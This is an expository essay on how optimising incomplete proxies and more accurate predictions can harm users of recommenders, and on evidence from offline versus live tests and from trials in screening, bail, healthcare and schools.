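*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective includes only some of the things people care about. In its example, the designer of a recommender values four things equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100.

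The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality. Suppose the feed starts out chronological, with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that nothing can fall below zero. The system might then pass through these stages:

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
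|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well at first, so early results would look good. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by only 1%, while true utility falls by 12% and ends below its starting level under the chronological feed. If better predictions move the system further down the table, they help up to the second row and do harm after that.

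Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimising an incomplete proxy converges, everything the proxy omits ends at its minimum. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. Under conditions roughly equivalent to diminishing returns, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad, provided that something the proxy omits can fall far enough. The result depends on resources being scarce, so that more of one thing means less of another. Where a feed still has slack, an engineer may be able to improve both revenue and diversity, and the argument does not yet apply.

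They consider two remedies. The first is to require the system to leave diversity and well-being unchanged. This prevents harm, but in this example it also prevents any improvement, because the feed starts at the limit of its resources. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy. Combining the two works best. The designer first lets the system trade revenue against diversity while everything else stays fixed, which brings both to 5 and utility to 18. A second round that trades engagement quality against well-being raises utility to 20. X's frequent changes to its weights are revisions of this general kind, but they help users only if someone at the company can tell what users are getting too little of, and the example includes well-being because it is so hard to measure.

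### A shop that recommends its own products

The platforms in the models so far have lacked information about what users value, but a platform can steer users even when it has that information. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) models an intermediary that knows exactly which of two sellers suits each customer better, but owns one of the sellers. Customers are spread evenly along a line with a seller at each end, and the further a customer is from a seller, the worse the match. The intermediary sends customers to the rival if they are clearly suited to it, but sends those in the middle to its own shop.

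An example with invented numbers shows how this affects prices. Suppose that the sellers compete only on price and have no costs, that a complete mismatch is as bad for a customer as paying 10 more, and that every customer relies on the intermediary and buys from one of the two sellers. Without steering, both sellers charge 10 and each customer goes to the better match. The average customer pays 10 and loses the equivalent of another 2.5 from imperfect matching, for a total of 12.5.

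| Customers' attitude to the advice | Share sent to the intermediary's own shop | Its price | Rival's price | Average cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They receive honest advice | 50% | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| They know how much steering there is | 60% | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| They trust biased advice completely | 100% | 20 | 0 | 25 |

The favoured shop can raise its price because some customers will come anyway, and the rival cuts its price to win back the customers it can. When customers trust the intermediary completely, it sends them all to its own shop at twice the price that shop would charge under honest recommendations, even though the rival's product is free.

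The middle row shows the most steering that customers will accept if they know its extent. Half of those sent to the intermediary's shop would be better off with the rival, but none of them knows which half they are in. On average, following the advice is as good as going against it. Such advice is worth following only because the matching is accurate, so a better predictor gives an intermediary advice it can sell and also some room to steer customers against their interests.

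De Cornière and Taylor call this situation "conflict", because a seller earns more per customer by offering customers less. In the opposite case, "congruence", a seller earns more per customer by offering a better product. A free map service funded by advertising is an example, if advertisers pay more to appear beside better content. Steering then gives the favoured service a larger audience and so more reason to invest in quality. Customers can be better off with steering than without it if quality is cheap to provide and the two services are close substitutes, but steering still leaves them worse off if quality is expensive or the services suit very different people.

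Remedies can therefore harm customers. A duty to give honest advice always helps customers under conflict, but under congruence it can reduce the incentive to invest. Making the intermediary sell its shop helps customers under conflict but hurts them under congruence. Requiring the intermediary to send half of the customers to each seller leaves customers worse off in both cases, because sellers who are sure of half the market compete less.

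### Learning what fools people

In de Cornière and Taylor's model, the intermediary has information about which product is the better match. A platform can also learn which products people will overrate. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, call such products "glossy". One of their examples is a mobile game that has slick graphics and easy early wins but later depends on in-game purchases.

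Each product in the model is either good, with a value of 1 to the user, or bad, with a value of 0. The user learns about a product by using it, and only bad products produce bad news. They all do so eventually, but if a bad product is glossy, the bad news cannot begin until the gloss has worn off. The platform offers one product at a time and charges the most that the user will pay, which is the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good. Before the platform has data on similar users, it knows no more than the user does, so it offers whichever product looks best and moves on to the next when bad news arrives. Once it has the data, it can tell which products start out glossy for this user, who doesn't realise that the platform knows this.

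Suppose half of all products are good and worth 1 to a user, the rest are bad and worth nothing, and half of the bad ones are glossy. A user who knows only this will pay 0.5 for any of them. The platform knows that the glossy ones are bad. Two thirds of the others are good, so it could use the same data to offer the user either a product worth 0.67 on average or one worth nothing, for 0.5 in both cases.

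The platform's choice depends on how long gloss lasts. If gloss wears off quickly, a glossy product will soon disappoint the user and lower the price the platform can charge, so the platform earns more by guiding the user to non-glossy products. If gloss lasts, the user becomes more confident in the product as no bad news arrives, and the platform can gradually raise the price. In this example, the price of a worthless product rises to about 0.67. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that better data raise the platform's profit in both cases, but raise the user's welfare only when gloss fades fast enough, and lower it when gloss lasts long enough.

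A larger catalogue increases the harm. In the example, a quarter of all products are glossy, so a platform with 5 products has a 76% chance of having at least one glossy product, and a platform with 10 has a 94% chance. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss is long-lasting and users can barely tell products apart in advance, adding products eventually lowers users' welfare. In most economic models, extra options can't hurt people because they can ignore what they don't want.

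The result depends on users not knowing what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any offer other than the best-looking product as a sign of manipulation and refuse to buy. The platform could then not use its data either to harm users or to help them.

### When better prediction leaves the user worse off

In all of these models, more accuracy makes the platform better at finding the options that best meet its objective. This harms the user when those options are, on balance, worse for the user than the ones the platform would otherwise have picked.

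This can be quantified using the two-selves table. Suppose a platform repeatedly chooses between the feed in the top row and an alternative, and always picks the one it predicts will have the longer session. Its predictions are right with probability *a*. When the alternative is the more moreish feed, the user's expected utility is 4 − 3*a*, so better prediction lowers it. When the alternative is the feed that stays interesting for longer, expected utility is 4 + 5*a*, so better prediction raises it. Across a mix of both kinds of choice, better prediction lowers the user's expected utility if more than five-eighths of the choices involve the more moreish feed, and raises it if fewer do.

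So the same improvement in a model could help users of an educational video site and harm users of a gossip site, and the model's accuracy score would not show whether the improvement was helpful or harmful.

Steering and manipulation are a different problem because the platform may already know what is good for the user. Extra accuracy then harms the user if it reveals more ways to profit from the user's mistakes than from a good match, and if the mistakes last long enough to be profitable. The booking app in the earlier example couldn't exploit mistakes this way because its signal was only about the quality of the room. If the signal had been about which bad rooms the user would take longest to complain about, more accuracy could have harmed the user.

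### The case that long-run profit protects users

An obvious objection to these models is that a business that makes its customers worse off will lose them, because they will stop visiting, tell others or switch to a better competitor. On this view, the models describe short-sighted companies, and a company that looks far enough ahead will treat its users well out of self-interest.

The reply works only if users notice that they are worse off and have a better alternative. The operator must also lose more from their departure than it gains from the treatment that drove them away.

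In the two-selves model, people visit a platform only if it leaves them at least as well off as staying away, so an operator that wants to keep its users can't let their net benefit fall below zero. That is a low minimum when a different feed would have given them 4 or 5. Whether the operator stops before reaching it depends on how much users' alternatives differ. With v = 2 and q = 0.8, a person visits only if W times the average session length is no more than 10. The table shows the outcome for two invented populations whose alternatives are spread evenly over the range given.

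| Moreishness (p) | Average session | Share who visit, if W is 0.5 to 2 | Total viewing per person | Share who visit, if W is 0.5 to 1 | Total viewing per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 78% | 4.7 | 100% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 41% | 3.7 | 100% | 9 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 33% | 3.3 | 100% | 10 |

An operator that wants the most total viewing will choose content with no moreishness if many people have good alternatives, and this is also best for its users. If nobody has a very good alternative, the operator can double its viewing without losing anyone, but the average user's benefit falls from 6.25 to 2.5 per session.

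Even in the first population, an operator who measures only the people still visiting will miss the loss, because their average session length rises all the way down the table. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the measure has to include the people who stopped coming. The users in their model also know in advance how moreish the platform is. Real users may take months to find out, so a two-week live test will record the longer sessions but miss most of the departures.

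Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, examine the same tension in shops and search sites that divert people into looking at more than they came for, as a supermarket does by putting the milk at the back. Diversion raises revenue per visit but reduces the number of visits. An operator that maximises total revenue, the product of the two, will increase diversion until a further 1% gain in revenue per visit reduces visits by 1%. It will avoid diversion altogether only if even a small amount reduces visits by a larger percentage than it raises revenue per visit. A platform can measure how strongly visits respond by varying the number of ads it shows.

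In the steering example, when customers learn from an intermediary's reputation how biased its advice is, the favoured shop's price falls from 20 to 12 and the average cost to customers falls from 25 to 13, most of the way back to 12.5. De Cornière and Taylor derive their version of this result for a rule requiring intermediaries to disclose their bias, and note that it can equally represent a reputation built up over time. Some steering always remains under conflict, and under congruence reputation may not restrain steering at all, because customers who know about it still do well to follow the advice.

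For reputation to limit bias, customers must also learn how biased the results are, which is difficult if a search engine steers them on only a few kinds of query. Reputation is an even weaker check on manipulation, which is most profitable when users take a long time to discover that a product is bad. They may take decades to discover that a site recommended a poor pension, much longer than for a bad restaurant. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, a summary of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, treats gloss (a product's misleading appeal) that fades quickly as equivalent to users who quickly correct their mistakes.

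The most profitable recommendations also depend on how demanding customers are. *Inflated Recommendations* (2025) models some consumers as picky about the match and others as flexible. If too few are picky, the most profitable recommendations are only partly informative, and even the picky consumers may not be protected. A large enough group of picky consumers can protect the flexible ones as well.

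Competition between platforms limits search diversion less than people seem to expect. Hagiu and Jullien, in *Search Diversion and Platform Competition*, find that when platforms charge consumers a fixed fee for access, competing platforms choose the same amount of diversion as a monopolist would. A likely reason is that rivals can compete for customers through the fee and leave the design of the service alone. Customers may well gain from the lower fee, but they spend just as long looking for what they want.

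Platforms that charge for access, however, have less incentive to divert than platforms that cannot charge, and platforms that in effect pay people to join have more. The two-selves model gives a similar result. If all users were alike and an operator could charge each of them up to the full value of a session, it would earn most from the feed that benefited them most and would gain nothing from moreishness. Users would pay everything that feed was worth to them.

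## Accuracy on past data compared with results in live tests

The models above assume that a platform with better predictions gets more of what it wants, whether or not its users benefit. Companies can check this assumption by scoring a new prediction system on past data and then comparing it with the old one in a live test on real users. The two results often disagree, even when the company judges success only by clicks or bookings.

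### The Netflix Prize and the move away from ratings

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings of one to five stars and scored entries by their average error on ratings it had held back. Cinematch's error was about 0.95 stars. In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won by blending the predictions of hundreds of models, which reduced the error to about 0.86 stars.

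Three years of work on the Netflix Prize cut the error in predicted ratings by less than a tenth of a star. Netflix had already adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, but it never deployed the full winning blend because its engineers decided the extra accuracy did not justify the work of deploying it. Netflix was also moving to streaming, where it could see what people played and what they abandoned.

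*Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) quotes two Netflix engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who wrote that ranking by predicted rating "can exclude items that the member would want to watch". Someone may give five stars to a long documentary about a famine and still prefer a three-star comedy after work. Netflix stopped paying for accuracy in predicting ratings partly because it had come to care more about predicting what members would play and enjoy, which it did using many kinds of behaviour.

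Zhao and colleagues tested a similar change of target on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In 2017 they randomly assigned 1,508 volunteers to six recommenders. Two of these used the same standard method, but one predicted star ratings and the other predicted positive actions, such as clicking for details or adding a film to a wish list. A third blended both predictions and adjusted the blend as users responded. These are the results for each user's first month:

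| What the recommender predicts | Front-page views per user | Further pages of recommendations browsed | Front-page views with a positive action | Front-page views with a negative action | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 9.6 | 41.8 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 2.89 |
| Actions | 13.1 | 72.6 | 14.7% | 5.2% | 3.03 |
| Both, blended | 14.1 | 48.4 | 13.3% | 4.9% | 3.00 |

Predicting actions doubled the rate of positive responses and more than doubled the rate of negative ones, such as low ratings and clicks on "not interested". It was clearly better by page views, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the six recommenders. Each satisfaction average is based on only about 60 answers, so the survey could have missed a modest difference.

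Users who browsed more pages were less satisfied, perhaps because they were still looking for something to watch. The blended recommender kept most of the extra activity without a significant rise in browsing. Zhao and colleagues trained another of the six to make users return within a week, but it did not increase return visits. Accuracy still mattered to users. Of the ten perceptions in the survey, the feeling that recommendations matched their tastes was the strongest predictor of satisfaction.

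### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez, data scientists at the travel site Booking.com, published a paper in 2019 on what they had learned from about 150 machine-learning models. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, reproduces their description of one analysis. They compared each new model with one that had already proved its value in a randomised test. For models that sort cases into two classes, they measured accuracy as the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For models that rank items, they averaged 1 divided by the position of the first correct item. They then compared the gain in accuracy with the change in a business measure, such as the share of visitors who book, in a new randomised test.

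Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the two, based on 23 comparisons covering 46 of the 150 models. With so few comparisons, the 90% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.27. The result is therefore consistent with either a weak positive relationship or a moderate negative one, but a relationship strong enough to make live tests unnecessary is unlikely.

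*150 successful machine learning models*, a blog summary of the paper, lists four reasons why better accuracy on past data may not improve results in live tests. One is that a product may already have gained all the bookings that better prediction could bring. Another is that the old and new models may agree about most users, so the change affects few people. In an example from Motohashi's slides, the old model is right 80% of the time. The new one corrects half of the old model's errors but makes new mistakes in 5% of cases, so it is right 85% of the time and differs from the old model for only 15% of users.

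The third explanation is that very precise predictions can unsettle people, which Booking.com illustrated with a destination recommendation model. The fourth is that a model may get too good at predicting a proxy. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one the user was viewing. Users clicked on these hotels, presumably to compare them, but then had so many near-identical options that fewer users booked.

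In the first two explanations, greater accuracy does not lead to better outcomes. The hotel model accurately predicted clicks when the goal was bookings, so its engineers could have spent years improving those predictions without increasing bookings.

A slow model can also do worse in a live test than its accuracy on past data suggests. Booking.com deliberately slowed its site and found that a delay of about 30% reduced conversions by about 0.5%. A more accurate model that takes longer to run can lose conversions this way, even if its better predictions gain some, and a test on past data will not show the loss.

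Accuracy can still be valuable despite these results, because the analysis compared each new model with one that already worked. Booking.com's machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects.

### Airbnb and the difficulty of seeing small gains

Airbnb also gained more from early improvements than from later ones. Replacing a hand-written ranking formula with its first machine-learned model produced one of the largest increases in home bookings in the company's history, according to *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search*, a summary of a paper by Airbnb engineers. After many further versions, the gains stopped. The company then tried neural networks, and the first one it launched made no difference to bookings.

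Later networks improved both bookings and NDCG on past data. One breakthrough came from training the network on pairs of listings, one booked and one not, and giving more weight to pairs whose order mattered more for NDCG. Another came from using ten times as much training data. Failed attempts still outnumbered successful ones. Eppo's *machine learning teams are ab experimentation teams* reports that Airbnb's ranking team compared 20 model versions and found only a loose correlation between results on past data and results in live tests. Most versions did very well on past data but had no effect live. Eppo sells software for running live tests and gives no figure for the correlation.

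A live test can also show no effect because the effect is too small to detect. *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024) describes even a 0.2% increase in the number of guests who book and do not cancel as very significant and hard to achieve. If 5% of a site's visitors book, a company needs about 750,000 visitors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.1%. It needs about 75 million for each version to have the same chance of detecting a relative rise of 0.2%, from 5% to 5.01%.

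This noise also weakens any correlation between past-data scores and live results. Suppose the true effects of new models on bookings have a standard deviation of 0.1% and the error in measuring each effect has a standard deviation of 0.3%. Even a score that predicted the true effects perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with the measured effects. A fairly useful score, with a correlation of 0.6 with the true effects, would have a correlation of about 0.19 with the measured ones, which is inside Booking.com's interval. If Booking.com's tests were this noisy, its 23 comparisons could not distinguish a fairly useful score from a useless one.

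### Where past data predict live results well

Amazon's results are much more favourable to evaluation on past data. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of search rankers. For each pair, the study showed shoppers a single list that merged both rankers' results and measured how many products they bought. This method is far more sensitive than an ordinary A/B test. The study then checked whether 36 past-data scores would have picked the winner.

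The best scores correctly identified the better ranker in 94% of all pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference, compared with 50% for guessing. NDCG based on actual purchases did best. Scores based on estimated purchase probabilities, which are meant to correct for a product's position on the page, were right in only 62–75% of all pairs.

Several differences could explain the contrast with Booking.com. Amazon's test was more sensitive, and Wang and colleagues checked only which ranker was better, whereas a correlation also depends on the size of the difference. The best scores also counted purchases, which is almost exactly what the live test measured. The result doesn't show whether shoppers were happy with what they bought.

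An experiment at OTTO, a German online shop, shows how much it matters whether the two measures match. For *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) built one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, they tested a different balance on each of five randomly chosen groups of users and recorded about 26.5 million impressions.

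The past-data score for clicks was the share of clicked items that the model had ranked in its top 20. When this score rose by 1%, the live click rate rose by about 0.9%, but the share of clicks that led to an order fell by about 0.2%. The score was therefore a good guide to the live click rate but a misleading guide to the order rate. OTTO still sold more in total by favouring clicks, because the extra clicks outweighed the lower order rate.

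### Why past data mislead

A log of how people responded to what the old system showed them does not record how they would have responded to anything else.

Suppose an old system showed film A to 100 people, and 30 of them watched it. It never showed them film B, which 50 of them would have watched. Measured against this log, a new model that recommends A first scores 30 hits and one that recommends B first scores none, even though B would get more views in a live test. The more a new model differs from the old system, the more often it recommends items the log has no results for, which makes past data less reliable for judging it.

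If the old system sometimes showed B at random, engineers can correct for this by reweighting the results. Suppose it showed B to 10 of 1,000 users and 5 watched. Each of those 10 users then counts as 100, so the estimate is that half of all users would watch B. But with only 10 users, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. If the old system never showed B, there is nothing to reweight. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) argues that the central flaw of such tests is that they reward a model for finding what users already found and give it no credit for finding something better.

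*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) measures how much incomplete logs distort comparisons between models. It ranks 97 versions of film recommenders twice, first using ordinary MovieLens ratings and then using fuller judgements from 51 users, who said how interested they were in films that several algorithms had picked for them.

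The main test checked each model's top ten for films that users were very interested in. On this test, the best log-based method had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the fuller judgements, which means it put about 65% of pairs of models in the right order. The model that did best on the fuller judgements ranked 23rd at best on the log-based tests. This was not a live test, and 51 people is a small sample, but it shows that log-based tests rank models wrongly even before speed, page design or long-term satisfaction are considered.

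This problem may be smaller in Amazon's logs. When a shopper searches for a particular product by name, any competent ranker will show much the same items, so the logs already cover most of what a new ranker would show.

### Whether the gap has closed

As of late 2026, the gap between accuracy on past data and results in live tests has not closed, although its size varies a lot between companies. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) reports that gains on past data had consistently led to live gains for earlier rankers on one delivery platform. The first version of the platform's new ranker raised the share of customers trying a new shop by 5.5% and overall conversion by 0.16%. *A Smart Instant Book Filter Model based on Dual-Objective Optimization* (2026) found that changes in live bookings on a booking site were proportional to changes in the past-data score. That study compared different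 settings of a single filter, which is easier than comparing different models. Companies also have more reason to publish successes than failures.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that could both complete and edit code for Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. The model beat its predecessor on all three sets of completion tasks, raising accuracy on one of them from 75.9% to 82.3%. But in a live test, programmers using the new model dismissed 12% more suggestions per person and kept 13% less suggested text after 30 seconds. The two results are not directly comparable, because in the live test the predecessor was paired with a separate completion model, as it was in the real product.

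Microsoft's team then changed how the editor handled the new model's suggestions. With those changes, dismissals were 10% lower than under the old system, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of measures tested. One of these changes, which stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, cut dismissals by 22% without any change to the model.

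Companies mostly use past data to decide what to test and live results to decide what to launch. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that 24 candidates went into live tests over two stages of development, each of which ended with one model good enough to release. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) describes the same approach for an online shop's search engine, where each version ran live on 5% of search traffic for two weeks. Wilm and Normann also use live tests to find out which past-data scores to trust.

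Academic research has changed less, partly because few academics have a platform on which to run live tests. The 2019 review *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* looked at studies that had compared algorithms both on past data and in live tests. In most of them, the most accurate algorithm on past data was not the most successful one live. The review concluded that each business has to check for itself whether scores such as NDCG are useful. In 2025, Said and colleagues wrote that standard practice had barely changed and that most papers still tested models on one or two familiar datasets.

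Some companies now also measure relevance separately from user behaviour, before launch and during live tests. *SAGE* (2026) describes a job-search service that uses an AI judge to score results against a written policy. When a fault damaged the search results, the judge's main warning measure rose by 40% in a week. The closest behavioural measure of relevance, which compares how often people dismiss jobs with how often they apply, barely changed.

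## Trials and evaluations of predictions used in medicine, courts, schools and marketing

A company running a live test usually measures only clicks or purchases. Hospitals, courts and schools wait longer for results, but they can find out whether a forecast led to an earlier diagnosis or helped a student graduate. Most of them also don't sell attention. When an accurate forecast fails to help in these fields, the cause is more often a badly chosen target, or how people used the forecast, than an operator profiting at someone's expense.

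### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. From April 2021 to December 2022, a trial at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to this routine or to AI-supported screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

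*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same trial, describes how radiologists used the AI. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to look at the marks only after reading the scan themselves. They were also told to recall any woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

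| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. It had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers, so false alarms hardly changed (772 against 765).

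The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that AI support could have prevented as many as 0.70 interval cancers per 1,000 women or added as many as 0.28. The researchers had set out to show that the rate would be no more than 20% higher with AI, and they did.

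This affects how to read the 80.5%, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some may never have caused harm, in which case those women had treatment they did not need.

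The types of extra cancer found are fairly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that AI support did not find more low-grade, non-invasive cancers, which are the least likely to progress. But none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

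The trial met most of the conditions under which better prediction should, in theory, help. The target was cancer itself, which doctors confirmed from tissue samples, and each range of scores had an assigned action. Even if detecting the extra cancers had brought no benefit, needing fewer readings would have been valuable in a country short of breast radiologists.

All the scans came from one make of machine and went through one AI system, and most of the sixteen radiologists were experienced, so results may differ at other clinics. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* argues that gains depend on the tool and on how a clinic uses it. In a Danish programme it describes, AI-assisted reading found about one more cancer per 1,000 women with 20.5% fewer recalls. In another Swedish study, replacing one of the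 two radiologists with AI led to 4% more cancers found and 4% fewer recalls.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

American judges who set bail need to know whether a defendant will return to court if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that detaining the defendants the model ranked riskiest would have reduced the number who missed court by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

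Models that predict defendants' behaviour are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. If a model would release someone the judge jailed, the records contain no outcome to check its prediction against. Recommender logs similarly do not record how users would have responded to items they were not shown.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences in strictness between judges who receive cases more or less at random. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with a similar mix of cases releases 80, and 14 miss court. The model then picks the 10 riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known because they were released. If 6 of those 10 missed court, jailing all 10 would have left 80 people released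 and 12 missed appearances, 2 fewer than the strict judge had.

The method can only test a model that jails more people than a lenient judge does, not one that releases people whom every judge would have jailed. For the headline estimates, the researchers had to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar ages, charges and records. If judges noticed something in the courtroom that the records leave out, the people they detained could be riskier than their records suggest, and the real gain would be smaller. The model also did better than the judges in the comparison between lenient and strict judges, which does not need this assumption.

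A judge may also care about things other than whether defendants return to court. A model that reduced missed appearances by releasing more violent people would not be an improvement. In the simulations, the model's choices also reduced rearrests for every category of crime, including violent crime. The researchers could also design a version that reduced racial disparities in detention and kept most of the gain.

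These were simulations in which the model made the decision. In real courts, the judge sees a risk score and can ignore it.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of about 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital to examine one widely used product.

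The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the software was built to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Cost can seem a reasonable proxy for need because sick people cost more to treat than healthy ones and insurers already record every payment. The software predicted cost well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so testing its calibration by race would have revealed little wrong.

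Spending also depends on how much care people manage to get. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, which only 3% of patients exceeded, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

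Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until no Black patient below the cut-off was sicker than a white patient above it. This raised the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. A more accurate forecast of cost would not have corrected the problem, because the difference in spending between Black and white patients was real.

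The researchers then used the same data to train models to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also contacted the software's developer, which found the same bias in its own records of about 3.7 million patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score.

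The developer worked on a different target once it saw the gap, which suggests that cost was a poorly chosen proxy rather than a way to increase profit. An insurer that wants to save money might choose cost as the target on purpose.

The new target, a count of chronic conditions, leaves out undiagnosed illnesses. The study also did not test whether joining the programme made anyone healthier, and the sickest patients do not always benefit most from extra care. The same basic mistake is still a concern in medicine, and in October 2026 Sánchez listed badly specified proxies among the characteristic errors of clinical AI.

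### Customers who leave and customers an offer would keep

Companies that sell subscriptions often predict which customers are about to leave and send them an offer. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested this practice in two field experiments, one at a mobile phone company in the Middle East and one at a membership organisation in North America. In each experiment, randomly chosen customers received an offer or gift meant to make them stay.

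Ascarza used a randomised comparison to estimate how likely each type of customer was to leave and how much the offer changed that likelihood. The customers most likely to leave were often not those the offer affected most. In both experiments, choosing customers by the predicted effect of the offer would have kept more customers than choosing those at highest risk.

Invented numbers show how this can happen:

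| Group of 100 customers | Leave without an offer | Leave with an offer | Customers the offer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Moderate risk | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Low risk | 5 | 6 | −1 |

A company that can afford 100 offers would keep 2 customers by sending them to the highest-risk group and 10 by sending them to the moderate-risk group. Many in the highest-risk group may have already moved house or signed up with a rival. With a better forecast of who will leave, a company targeting the highest-risk customers would send even more of its offers to people like them. Liu and colleagues analysed the same problem in theory for a college that knows which students will drop out but not what would help them.

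A negative result like the one in the last row has occurred in practice. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes a phone company that advised randomly chosen customers to switch to plans that would save them money. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of those who received no advice. The researchers suggest that the message prompted people to think about a subscription they had been renewing out of habit.

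This campaign failed for the company, but it may have helped some of the customers who left, if they found a better deal elsewhere. Retention measures what the operator wants, and even a perfect estimate of who will respond to an offer does not show who would be better off staying.

A company also has to run an experiment to estimate the effect of an offer, because it has to know what similar customers do without the offer. To train a model that predicts who will leave, it needs only records of past departures, which may be partly why companies chose that target.

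### Dropout forecasts in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that predicted middle-school pupils' chances of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school, and labelled the pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using records of about 215,000 pupils.

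The forecasts sorted pupils well. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labelled high-risk. The predicted probabilities were too pessimistic, but this did not affect the overall ranking of pupils much.

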